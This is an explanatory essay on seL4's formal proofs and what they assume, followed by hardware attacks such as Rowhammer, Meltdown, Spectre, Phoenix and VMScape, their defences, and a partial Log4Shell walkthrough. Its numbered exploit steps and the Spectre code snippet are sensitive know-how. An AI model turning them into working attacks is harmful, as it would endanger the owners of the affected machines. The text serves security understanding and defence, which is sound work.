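The security proofs for seL4 start from a policy that lists a system's components and what each may do to the others. For example, a drone's policy might allow the camera component only to send messages to the flight component. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes the main results.

The first result is that the camera cannot gain more authority than the policy gives it, however long the system runs. Integrity then means that the camera cannot change data it has no authority to change. It can affect the flight component's message buffer and the state of the receiving thread, but not the rest of that component's memory.

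Confidentiality limits what a component can learn. If the policy forbids information to flow from the flight component to the camera, the camera must observe the same thing in any two runs of the system that differ only in the flight component's secrets. Confidentiality needs more care than integrity, because a specification that lets a system call return "any number" also permits code that returns a secret. The specification therefore can't leave open choices that code could use to reveal secrets.

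The confidentiality theorem took 3.5 person-years to prove, and Murray and van Oorschot explain that it comes with a severe restriction. The system must turn off device interrupts, the signals by which a device reports that it needs attention, because the kernel does not isolate one component's interrupts from another's. Drivers then have to check their devices repeatedly. The theorem doesn't apply with interrupts on, even if a designer only wants to isolate memory and accepts leaks through interrupts. When Murray and van Oorschot wrote in 2018, nobody had proved a version for that case.

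Availability means that one component can't take away another's access to resources. seL4 achieves this for memory by having no heap in the kernel, which is unusual. A program that creates a thread has to supply the memory for the kernel's records of that thread, so it can use up only its own memory.

### What it cost

According to Heiser, the first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years, excluding work on tools that the team could reuse. The proof took 200,000 lines to verify 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. The team verified fewer than 800 lines of code per person-year. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines to cover more features, processors and properties.

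Larger programs take disproportionately more effort to verify. Heiser cites a finding that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. A kernel of 40 million lines, roughly the size of Linux, has about 4,700 times as much code as the seL4 of 2009. If effort grew only in proportion to the code, verifying such a kernel would take about 52,000 person-years. If the specification grew in proportion to the code and effort grew with the square of the specification, it would take over 240 million person-years. AI systems that write proofs could reduce this effort, but a team would still have to write and check an enormous specification.

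Under the square law, splitting a specification into k equal, independent parts would ideally reduce the total effort to 1/k, although the interfaces between the parts add to it. seL4 itself doesn't divide well because its functions depend heavily on one another, but the software that runs on it can be divided. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines of code, which the kernel isolates from one another. One of its network drivers has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775.

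Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. Murray and van Oorschot note that editing one line can invalidate large amounts of reasoning. A team that has to fix a flaw urgently may have to choose between shipping the fix without a current proof and waiting until the proof is repaired.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of assumptions that is unusually frank for a security product.

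About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and a similar number on other processors, handle entering and leaving the kernel and accessing hardware directly. The proofs assume that these lines are correct. If one of them failed to restore a register, a program might resume with another program's data.

The seL4 proofs assume that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent initial state. About 1,200 lines of boot code produce that state. If this code left a page table that exposed the kernel's memory, the proofs would rest on a false assumption. The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a precise specification, but that work isn't part of the current proof.

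seL4's proofs hold only if the processor behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody tampers with it, and it runs within its operating conditions. Heiser says that "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or an attacker can disturb it, as in a Rowhammer attack.

The seL4 proofs assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and its TLB, which holds copies of page-table entries. If the kernel withdraws a program's access to a page but leaves the old entry in the TLB, the program may still be able to use the page. The proofs also assume that managing the caches and TLB does not affect the kernel's own behaviour.

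The kernel's own memory accesses also go through virtual memory page tables. The team proved a set of conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. People had to work out those conditions themselves, and Isabelle can't detect a missing one.

**Devices that access memory directly.** A network card can use direct memory access (DMA) to write incoming packets to memory without going through the page tables. A malicious driver could give the card an address inside the kernel, and the next packet would overwrite kernel memory. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave well, so their drivers are part of the trusted computing base. Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that restricts where devices can write, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified version takes it into account.

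The confidentiality proof covers information that one program leaves in the kernel's storage for another to find, but not timing channels, which leak information through differences in how long operations take. The seL4 Foundation says that its hardware model omits some channels, and researchers at UNSW are working on a defence called time protection.

The proofs also depend on ordinary logic and on Isabelle checking them correctly. A small core of Isabelle does the checking, and a separate program can repeat it, so a checking error is much less likely than an error in the assumptions above.

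The foundation argues that a short, explicit list of assumptions greatly reduces the work of trusting a system. This is convincing for the assembly and boot code, because experts can repeatedly review 1,540 lines. The hardware assumption takes one line on the list but covers an entire processor, whose internal design most reviewers will never see.

### Which versions have a proof

Andronick points out in a slide for potential users, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, that people who download seL4 don't necessarily get a verified kernel. The proofs apply to particular settings on particular processors, and turning on a feature can produce a kernel they don't cover.

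In March 2026, Heiser listed three main gaps in seL4's verification. The proofs covered only a single processor core. They didn't cover the real-time version, known as MCS, which can limit a driver to, say, 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the most widely used of these processor types, was still in progress.

Two of the gaps have since narrowed. Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof of functional correctness for the real-time version on RISC-V on 29 June and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm on 21 August. The real-time version still lacks a finished proof on 64-bit Arm. The table combines these announcements with the foundation's list of configurations; "no" means the proof appears in neither source.

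| Version of seL4 | C code correct | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, standard | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V, standard | yes | yes | disputed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |
| Any processor, several cores | no | no | no |

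The first row applies to one board, the Sabre Lite. Another 32-bit Arm board on the seL4 Foundation's list of configurations has only a proof of functional correctness. For RISC-V, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a proof of the binary, but the foundation's list does not.

The last row matters most in practice because nearly every phone and server has several cores. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules proofs for the third quarter of 2028 for a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Since 2024, the carmaker NIO has sold cars that run seL4. Anyone assessing a product that uses seL4 needs to know which row it belongs to and whether its settings match the verified ones.

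### Attacks on a helicopter and a drone

The best adversarial test of seL4 came from HACMS, a DARPA programme. The test used the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the original version and gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they liked.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which handles communication with the ground and camera-based navigation. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how they did it:

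1. They moved the existing Linux software into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This alone added no security.
2. They split it into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management parts as small components that run directly on seL4, using Ivory, a language with proven type safety.
4. They left the camera software in its Linux virtual machine and assumed that attackers could break into it.

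In the second attack, the red team had all the code and documentation and access to all external communication. The organisers also gave them root access (full administrator rights) inside the camera's virtual machine, from which they tried to reach the rest of the system. In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

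The terms favored the attackers, who began with administrator rights that a real intruder would have had to win and knew exactly how the system worked. But the comparison with 2013 doesn't isolate the effect of the proof, because Boeing also changed the architecture, the programming language and the cryptography, and nobody tested the same design on an unverified microkernel. A good microkernel without a proof might have withstood the attacks too. The developers also acknowledge that the link between their analysis of the whole helicopter and the proofs about the kernel remained informal.

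In 2021, DARPA invited the public to attack the system in a "steal this drone" challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. The system defeated all attacks, according to *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022). This is weaker evidence than the helicopter test, because conference visitors have little time to study a target and the best of them may have spent that time on other things.

### Defects, and where they lay

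According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the team finished the integrity proof. The foundation also reports small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

If Isabelle has checked the proof, the C code matches the specification under the proof's assumptions, so any failure in practice must come from an assumption, the specification or unverified code. A count of zero defects in verified code is therefore almost guaranteed and less informative than it looks. It does show that Isabelle and the team's model of C have held up, but it leaves out defects outside the proof, which can still crash a machine.

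Two recently fixed flaws in seL4 could crash the whole machine, a kind of failure that the proofs exclude in the configurations they cover. Both flaws were in configurations that never had a proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer error on Arm systems that combine several cores with virtual machines. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed faulty record-keeping for virtual processors on x86. That flaw had been in the kernel since version 4.0.0, and a program needed only two fairly ordinary capabilities to exploit it.

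A third crash, fixed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), came from a flaw in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm. A program could ask the kernel to maintain the cache for a page that was no longer mapped, and the kernel could crash because it didn't check for this. The standard 32-bit version has the fullest set of proofs, but those proofs assume that cache operations don't affect the kernel's behaviour. In this case they could, so the proofs appear to have been valid but to have rested on a false assumption.

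The same release fixed several flaws that people found while proving the real-time version correct, which suggests how many such errors remain in comparable code without proofs. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of unverified versions and of code outside the proofs. Anthropic had reported some of the issues.

After finishing seL4's confidentiality proof in 2012, the team warned that the proof might miss information hidden in a part of the processor that the kernel never reads. They were thinking of someone carelessly moving seL4 to a new processor, but within a month Anna Lyons found such a channel on the Armv6 platform for which they had verified seL4.

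Arm processors keep a small record of whether a program has begun a certain kind of protected update to memory. The kernel didn't clear this record when switching between programs, so two programs that were supposed to be isolated could in principle use it to signal to each other, one bit at a time. The formal model of the hardware omitted the record because the kernel didn't use it, so the theorem could not cover it. In response, the team searched a fuller model of the processor for other such records. The new proof for 64-bit Arm explicitly covers two groups of registers whose contents can survive a switch, according to a talk in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

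### Applications on a correct kernel

A correct kernel gives each program exactly the access that its capabilities allow. A web shop with an SQL injection flaw has the same flaw on seL4, and an attacker can still read every record that the shop is allowed to read. The kernel only stops the attacker from going on to the payment code, and only if the developers put that code in a separate component.

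The system's designer also has to assign the capabilities correctly. Even a drone's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. seL4's developers therefore built tools that generate this configuration from a diagram of components and prove that it matches the diagram. The proofs don't establish that the diagram is sensible. On the helicopter, the compromised camera could still send false data to the mission manager, and the flight stayed safe partly because the mission manager checked that data.

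A device driver can be proved to match its specification and still fail, because the specification may be wrong. A driver has to send a device the right commands in the right order, and programmers learn the order from the manufacturer's datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW says in one of the summit talks that datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. His group avoids the problem by deriving the specification from the device's circuit design, which is possible for open hardware but rarely for commercial chips.

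### Other verified software

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011, the developers of Csmith tested it along with other compilers. Csmith generates random C programs, and a tester compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. Every other compiler tested had bugs in its middle stages, which transform and optimise the program. The seL4 Foundation quotes the finding that, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could find no case in which the version of CompCert then in development produced wrong code.

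Csmith had earlier found faults in unproved parts of CompCert. In one case, the compiler produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, a limit missing from CompCert's model of the processor. The developers had expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject such numbers, and it did. The theorem held, but the hardware model it relied on was incomplete, as it was for seL4 on Armv6.

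Verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, did worse. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved protocol code to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the protocol code itself.

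The contrast with CompCert probably owes much to what the software interacts with. A compiler reads a file and writes a file. A distributed system has to cope with lost messages, full disks and machines that restart halfway through an operation, and its developers have to state correctly how each of these behaves. An operating-system kernel also has complicated interactions with devices and processor features.

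Proofs about cryptographic protocols can fail in a different way. WireGuard is a protocol that sets up encrypted connections between computers. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a 2018 proof of its security by Dowling and Paterson, who found that they could not analyse the protocol's two phases separately by standard methods. They added a message to make this possible and proved the changed protocol secure. Their theorem may be correct, but WireGuard's users run the protocol without that message. Murray and van Oorschot call a result like this, which has no counterpart in deployed software, a "dangling proof".

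### How people misread a proof

In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot counted more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "zero bugs". The second search result for "seL4 proofs" was a page from the project explaining why the proofs don't guarantee any of these things.

Experts also find the theorem difficult. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand it well enough to teach it in two lectures. Buyers can't study the theorem this closely, and Murray and van Oorschot compare its assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Some buyers may have little reason to read the fine print, since choosing a "formally verified" product protects them from blame if something goes wrong.

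Changes made for a proof don't always improve security. Turning off interrupts reduces performance, even for owners who aren't concerned about the leaks this prevents. seL4's developers also introduced a special scheduler for the confidentiality proof and warned that it might create new timing channels, which the proof doesn't cover.

Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is still worth when one of its assumptions fails, and they know of no way to measure it. For seL4, that depends on which assumption fails. The forgotten record on Armv6 let two programs signal to each other but gave neither control over the other's memory, so integrity was unaffected. A hostile driver that could make a network card overwrite the kernel's memory would defeat integrity, confidentiality and availability.

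## Attacks through the hardware beneath the guarantee

The seL4 proofs, Rust's rules and the CHERI theorem all assume that the processor and memory work correctly. They describe the machine by its instruction set, which leaves out how long an instruction takes and what the chip does internally to run it faster. In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Toward transient-execution attack mitigations on CHERI*, Fuchs (2025) points out that the only constraint on a chip's internal design is that it must implement the instruction set.

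Some attacks exploit the difference between this model and real chips. Rowhammer changes the contents of memory that no program has written to. Spectre and Meltdown reveal the contents of memory without changing them.

### Rowhammer

A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row at a fixed interval, traditionally 64 milliseconds. To read a cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, and each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

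In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that an ordinary program can flip bits in memory on purpose. They found flips in 110 of 129 memory modules, and 139,000 activations were enough in the weakest. One activation takes about 50 nanoseconds, so an attacker can fit 1.28 million between refreshes, roughly nine times as many as the weakest module required.

A random flipped bit would probably just crash something. In 2015, researchers at Google used flips to take over a machine:

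1. The attacker's program hammers its own memory until it finds a cell that flips reliably.
2. It returns the memory around that cell to the operating system and makes the kernel create a huge number of page tables, so that one of them probably lands there.
3. It hammers the neighbouring row again. The flip changes an address in a page table, and one of the program's pages now probably refers to another page table.
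4. The program writes to that page and gives itself access to any memory it likes, including the kernel's.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Fetching data from main memory can take hundreds of processor cycles. During the wait, a fast processor runs later instructions. When it reaches a branch whose condition it can't evaluate yet, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. Instructions whose results are discarded are called transient. Discarding the results restores the registers and memory but not the cache, which still holds whatever data the transient instructions fetched.

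In Meltdown, the attacker runs a program that may not read kernel memory:

1. The program asks for a byte of kernel memory, which the page permissions forbid.
2. The processor passes the byte to the next instructions before it acts on the failed permission check.
3. Those instructions use the byte, say 83, to choose which of 256 places in the attacker's own array to read. Place 83 is now in the cache.
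4. The processor acts on the failed check and discards everything.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. Place 83 is much faster than the others, so the byte was 83.

Kernels commonly keep all of physical memory within their own reach, so the attacker could read other programs' data too.

Spectre uses code that belongs to the victim. Suppose a service contains these lines, and the attacker can choose `i`:

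```c
if (i < length) {
    x = secretless[i];
    y = table[x * 64];
}
```

The attacker sends valid values of `i` until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then sends a value far beyond the end of the array. If `length` is slow to arrive, the processor transiently reads a secret elsewhere in the victim's memory, then accesses a place in `table` that depends on the secret. The attacker can again use the cache to find out which place it was. Other versions make the processor mispredict where a jump will go, or whether a recent write affects a read.

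Meltdown depends on the processor checking permissions too late. Fuchs notes that AMD's processors never had the flaw and that newer designs avoid it without losing speed. Spectre is harder to repair because processors get much of their speed from prediction.

### What each attack does to the guarantees

| Attack | seL4 | Rust | CHERI | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | breaks the assumption that memory keeps what the kernel stored | breaks the same assumption for the program's data | breaks it for stored capabilities and possibly their tags | changed data, sometimes full control |
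| Meltdown | breaks the assumption that page permissions keep programs away from kernel memory | breaks no language rule, but another program may read the data | the original form failed on a research processor, but a version that forges capabilities worked | secrets from memory |
| Spectre | breaks no assumption of the proof, because the theorem excludes timing channels | bypasses bounds checks in transient execution only | bounds stop some versions, and the theorem excludes timing | secrets from memory |

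seL4's confidentiality theorem never covered timing, so Spectre doesn't contradict it. The seL4 Foundation says this gap affects only the confidentiality proof, so functional correctness and integrity hold regardless of what an attacker can time.

Meltdown also leaks its secret through timing, but first it lets a program compute with a byte of kernel memory that it has no permission to read, which the model rules out. Meltdown can't change that memory, but Rowhammer can, so none of seL4's properties is safe on a vulnerable machine. A flipped bit could also turn a valid Rust reference into a stray pointer, or widen the bounds of a CHERI capability while its tag stays set. These last two consequences follow from how Rust and CHERI store their data. Fuchs leaves Rowhammer out of his study.

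### How much designers had foreseen

Computer scientists have written about timing leaks since the 1970s. By 2018, cryptographic programmers routinely avoided memory accesses that depended on a secret. Chip makers generally left the problem to them. Fuchs quotes AMD advising programmers to write sensitive code in a way that helps prevent such attacks.

Spectre undermined this division of labour, because a processor can transiently run steps that the programmer ruled out. Randal (2023) says in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that the individual techniques weren't new, but that people hadn't thought such a sophisticated combination, or such severe effects, possible. Gruss (2025) says in his lecture slides, *Side-Channel Security*, that four teams independently discovered Spectre and Meltdown in 2017. Processors had by then worked this way for about two decades. Since four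 teams made the discovery within a year, the necessary techniques were probably already public and few people had tried to combine them.

Memory makers had also known since the 1970s that activity in one cell can disturb its neighbours. They treated this as a reliability problem and tested chips for it. The surprise in 2014 was that software could cause errors on demand in chips that had passed those tests.

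The seL4 team listed the assumption that hardware behaves as the model predicts, and Rowhammer violates it. But that assumption rules out every possible hardware fault, so it did not identify Rowhammer as a particular risk. The team was much more specific about timing channels, which it named as outside its proof years before Spectre used one.

### What attackers could do in 2025

Memory makers responded to Rowhammer with target row refresh. The chip looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows, and manufacturers keep the details secret.

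In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack on DDR5, the memory in current PCs and servers. They studied modules from SK Hynix, one of the largest manufacturers, and worked out when the chips weren't checking for hammering. Phoenix times its activations to those moments and corrects its timing when it drifts. It flipped bits in all 15 modules they tested, and on an ordinary PC it gained full administrator rights in as little as 109 seconds. The attacker must be able to run a program on the machine, but doesn't need special rights or physical access. Somebody must also have already analysed the countermeasure in the machine's memory module.

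Refreshing memory three times as often stopped Phoenix and slowed the machine by about 8%, but faster refreshing is not a general remedy. By 2020, researchers had found chips in which fewer than 10,000 activations could flip a bit, and an attacker can perform that many in about half a millisecond. Refreshing every DDR5 row within that time would require 64 times the normal refresh rate, which would leave no time for ordinary reads and writes.

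Kogler (2024) writes in *Colliding Worlds* that modern hardware is no longer affected by Meltdown or the related "data sampling" attacks, in which a processor transiently gives a program leftover data from its internal buffers, but new versions of Spectre have continued to appear.

VMScape, which ETH Zurich researchers also published in September 2025, attacks cloud computers. A cloud provider runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer and relies on the host system to keep them apart. The researchers found that AMD's Zen processors, through Zen 5, and an older Intel generation did not fully separate predictions learned inside a virtual machine from those used outside it. A customer could therefore train the processor to jump transiently to instructions the customer chose inside a program on the host. On a Zen 4 processor, this leaked 32 bytes a second.

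At that speed, reading a 32-byte encryption key takes one second, but reading a gigabyte of memory takes more than a year, so the attacker has to find out where the key is. They also have to get a virtual machine onto the same physical computer as their target. The Linux fix clears the predictor when the processor leaves a virtual machine, which typically reduces performance by around 1%.

Fuchs reports that new attacks of the Spectre and Meltdown type have appeared every year since 2018. Software fixes have mostly dealt with them one at a time, much as programmers patch single bugs. Several groups are instead trying to close whole classes of hardware vulnerability by construction.

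### Processors without speculation

The most direct remedy is to remove speculative execution. Randal (2023), in *Transient execution vulnerabilities in the security context of server hardware*, considers three designs: a processor with no speculation, one that speculates selectively, and a chip that combines speculative and non-speculative cores. With the third, a server could run its cryptography on a slow, non-speculative core and everything else on a fast, speculative one.

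Preventing transient execution stops all leaks through it, but slows the processor. On a mixed chip, somebody also has to decide correctly which programs handle secrets. Ordinary cache-timing attacks and Rowhammer would still work.

### Time protection

Operating systems have long given each program its own memory. Time protection is an attempt to do the same for the hardware that affects timing. Sison (2026), in the June talk *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, explains how timing can leak information between two programs that share a cache. A spy program, S, fills part of the cache with its data. Another program, T, then runs and pushes some of that data out. When S runs again, it reads the displaced data slowly, which reveals what memory T has used.

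seL4 researchers have built a version of the kernel that prevents this in three ways:

- **Partitioning.** Each program gets its own part of the large cache outside the processor core, so T can't push out S's data.
- **Flushing.** The small caches and predictors inside the core can't be divided, so the kernel resets them to a fixed state whenever it switches programs.
- **Padding.** Flushing takes longer if T has changed a lot of data, which would itself give S a clue. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts S.

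If flushing takes between 10 and 40 microseconds, for example, the kernel might always start S after 50 microseconds. The delay then gives S no information. The fixed time has to exceed the slowest possible flush, so the kernel's developers have to know how long that flush takes on each processor.

The team has tested time protection on Arm and x86 processors, and has ported it to RISC-V with help from the hardware. The proof is proving much more difficult. It has to show which addresses the kernel itself touches while it serves a program, because each one can leave a trace in the cache. Write T(X) for the addresses touched at level X of the seL4 proof, and D for the addresses that the security policy assigns to the program. The plan of 2024 was to establish

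T(C code) ⊆ T(design) ⊆ T(abstract specification) ⊆ D

The C code causes trouble because it touches addresses that don't appear in the abstract specification. The change also broke existing proofs. Sison counts more than 685 breakages, not including those the team had already repaired.

The team now fixes the permitted addresses in advance and is trying to prove that no reference between kernel objects leads outside them. In June 2026 it was still working on this proof for the abstract specification, with the C code to follow. The work covers only the simplest policy, which forbids any communication between programs.

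Allowing communication in only one direction creates another problem. Suppose S may send data to T through a shared page of memory, but T must not send anything back. If T writes to the page, even to erase it, S can later notice a change in timing. Some of T's reads have the same effect. The kernel therefore has to clear the page's traces from the large cache, and ordinary processors have no good way to do this. Varun Sethu, a student at UNSW, compared the options in 2025. Copying the data between separate pages was slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared memory wasted space. Forcing the data out by loading other data still leaked information. The team has turned to an experimental RISC-V chip whose cache can be flushed one partition at a time, and is adding the necessary padding to it.

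Even with a complete proof, time protection would leave some attacks open. It separates programs, so it does little about Meltdown, where the attacker's own program both leaves the trace in the cache and reads it. It also relies on cleaning up between one program and the next, so it doesn't stop a program running at the same time on another core from detecting when another program is keeping the shared connection to memory busy. seL4's proofs don't yet cover several cores.

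### Contracts between hardware and software

The instruction set tells programmers what results to expect from a chip but not what the chip may leak. Researchers have proposed adding a contract that defines the leaks. For a program p and a starting state s, let C(p, s) be everything that the contract allows an attacker to observe, for instance the addresses of all memory accesses. Let H(p, s) be what an attacker can really observe on the chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for all p, s and s′,

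C(p, s) = C(p, s′) ⇒ H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

A programmer then only has to show that two runs with different secrets have the same C. The chip's designers guarantee the rest. Neither needs to know the other's internal details, and the claim covers every program, including ones an attacker writes.

This is still mostly a research programme. Fuchs describes the field as in its infancy, with contracts that cover simplified instruction sets. A tool called Revizor tests commercial x86 processors against such contracts by looking for runs that should be indistinguishable but aren't. This can reveal a violation but can't prove that none exists. The definition of H also matters a great deal, because a contract about caches permits any amount of leakage through, say, power consumption.

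Fuchs instead restricts what a processor may do while it speculates, whatever the side channel. He argues that nobody can list all side channels, and that an attacker can't leak a secret the processor never fetched. One of his contracts requires every speculative access to obey the page permissions, which excludes the original Meltdown. Another restricts where the processor may continue after a branch or a return. Fixing the violations of that contract slowed his test processor by 1.8% on average.

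The contracts assume that the caches are safe in certain respects, and they leave out devices that access memory directly and the unit that looks up page tables.

### Transient execution on CHERI

Weeks after Spectre became public, Watson, Woodruff and colleagues assessed what it meant for their design in *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI)* (February 2018). They thought capability bounds might stop the version that bypasses a software bounds check. Leaks between compartments would remain, so they proposed giving the processor a number for each compartment.

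Fuchs investigated these questions on CHERI-Toooba, a research processor that speculates. In earlier work he had found that four kinds of Spectre attack were possible on it, although CHERI limited some of them. For instance, a mispredicted bounds check could not let an attacker reach beyond the capability's bounds. Two known kinds of Meltdown attack failed, but he discovered another kind that can exist only on a CHERI machine.

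The processor performed some capability operations, passed the results on, and finished checking them one cycle later. In the thesis, Fuchs turns this into a complete attack:

1. The attacker writes the bits of a capability that covers a secret in another part of the same process. Its tag is clear, so it is useless.
2. The attacker's code reaches a branch that depends on slow data, and the processor mispredicts it.
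3. A transient instruction turns the bits into a tagged capability. The check that would reject it hasn't finished.
4. The next instructions read the secret through the forged capability and leave a trace in the cache.
5. The processor discovers its misprediction and discards the capability, but the trace remains.

The attack read about 1.4 bytes a second without errors on a test processor running at only 50 MHz. Fuchs expects it to be significantly faster on a commercial chip. CHERI's monotonicity theorem still holds because the forged capability never becomes part of the program's official state, but the attacker reads the secret anyway.

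His remedy extends the theorem's idea to speculation by allowing transient instructions to use only capabilities that the program could legitimately reach. Immediately clearing the tag of an invalid result was enough to stop the forgery, with no measurable loss of speed or increase in chip area. Restricting speculative jumps added somewhat more overhead.

Fuchs tested for violations with random instruction sequences. About one in 40 exposed a forgery flaw, so he found the known flaws quickly. But if only one sequence in 100,000 triggers a flaw, 2,000 attempts will miss it 98% of the time. He wrote his contracts in ordinary English and left a formal proof that they prevent leaks to future work.

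They also do not stop some attacks. For example, an attacker can read data that a program has just overwritten if the processor mispredicts the order of a write and a read. The attacker holds a valid capability for that memory throughout, so the capability contract does not forbid the read.

Switches between compartments need separate protection. An instruction that halts speculation can take up to about 94 cycles on Morello, longer than the switch, which takes roughly 59. Fuchs instead puts a compartment number into every capability, an approach descended from the 2018 proposal. He measured no slowdown, but the hardware checks were turned off. He also couldn't test the security because nobody had adapted the software. He concludes that transient execution on CHERI is not yet a fully solved problem. Henes, Muench and colleagues study the same problem on Arm's chip in *Transient-execution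 attacks on the CHERI Morello platform* (2025).

### Counting row activations

The defense against Rowhammer that comes closest to closure by construction is a counter for every memory row. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, added per-row counters to DDR5 in 2024. The modules that Phoenix defeated were made between 2021 and 2024 and did not use them.

Each time the chip activates a row, it increases that row's counter. When the counter reaches a limit L, the chip signals the processor to pause and refreshes the neighbouring rows. Let H be the smallest number of neighbouring activations between refreshes that flips any bit, and let d be the number of extra activations a program can squeeze in before the pause. A row has one neighbour on each side, so no bit flips if

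2(L + d) < H

This holds for every pattern of accesses. The chip monitors accesses at all times, so an attacker can't exploit gaps in monitoring the way Phoenix does.

But the manufacturer has to know H, and the value has to be right for the weakest cell in every chip, at every temperature and age. The formula also assumes that only direct neighbours matter, but Google researchers flipped bits two rows away in 2021. It also ignores how long each activation lasts. In 2023, researchers described RowPress, in which a program keeps a row active for longer and needs far fewer activations to flip bits. Now that both effects are known, a designer can lower L to allow for them.

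The pauses also create a new leak, because they depend on which rows other programs have been using. In 2025, researchers showed that a program can learn about other programs by timing the pauses. A memory system that counts activations may therefore stop Rowhammer but add a channel that time protection has to close.

### Physical access

Fuchs excludes attackers who measure a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic signals, and those who tamper with it at the factory. The seL4 proofs also assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. These exclusions matter more for a drone or a payment terminal, which an attacker can take home, than for a server in a guarded building, though the operator's staff still have access to the server. In autumn 2025, researchers placed a circuit board costing about $50 between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to defeat the Intel and AMD features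 meant to protect a customer's data from the operator.

However, guarding a building doesn't prevent every physical attack, because some, such as Rowhammer, need only software. Kogler's thesis covers other such attacks, in which software exploits the physical properties of a processor that several customers share. He wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet explored what such sharing exposes.

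## What attackers use when a class is closed

Most intruders have easier options than Rowhammer or Spectre. They can trick an employee into giving them access, find a missing permission check, or attack a product whose makers never closed that class. Displacement means attackers who lose one route take another. If displacement were complete, closing a class would change how break-ins happen without preventing any.

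### Telling displacement from a real reduction

Suppose a country's firms suffer 100 break-ins a year, 60 through memory flaws and 40 by other routes, and then every vendor closes the memory flaws. If the other routes now account for 100 break-ins, all the attackers have switched. If they still account for 40, the closure has prevented 60. The share of break-ins by other routes is 100% either way, so shares can't tell the two cases apart. A better measure is

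D = (rise in attacks by other routes) / (fall in attacks by the closed route)

which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If other break-ins rose from 40 to 58, D would be 18/60, or 0.3.

Calculating D requires absolute counts and an estimate of how common the other routes would have become anyway. Android's yearly memory flaws fell by about 187 between 2019 and 2024, while its other flaws rose by about 44, so D would be 0.24 even if displacement caused the whole rise. But these are counts of reported flaws, and attacks could have followed a different pattern.

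D also counts all attacks equally, but an owner needs to know how much damage each one does, what it costs the attacker and how many systems it compromises. If criminals switched from a worm that infects 100,000 machines to telephoning one company at a time, D could be 1 even though most people would be much safer.

The absolute number of exploited vulnerabilities can rise because phones have become harder to break into. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's yearly count of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix is public. The count for mobile devices fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Part of that rise came from attacks that chained three or more vulnerabilities to reach one goal. If every attack needed three, 15 zero-days would amount to only five attacks. Researchers also recovered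 more complete chains in 2025, which raised the count further.

### Log4Shell: remote control without a memory error

Java is memory-safe, but in December 2021 attackers began taking over Java servers through Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

Log4j had a feature called lookups. If a message contained `${java:version}`, the library replaced those characters with the version of Java in use. Another lookup, which dated from 2013, could fetch an object from a directory server through a Java interface called JNDI. Now suppose that a website logs failed logins:

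```java
log.error("Login failed for {}", name);
```

1. In the name field, the attacker types a JNDI lookup that contains the address of their own server.
2. Log4j puts the name into the message, searches the finished message for lookups, and finds the attacker's.
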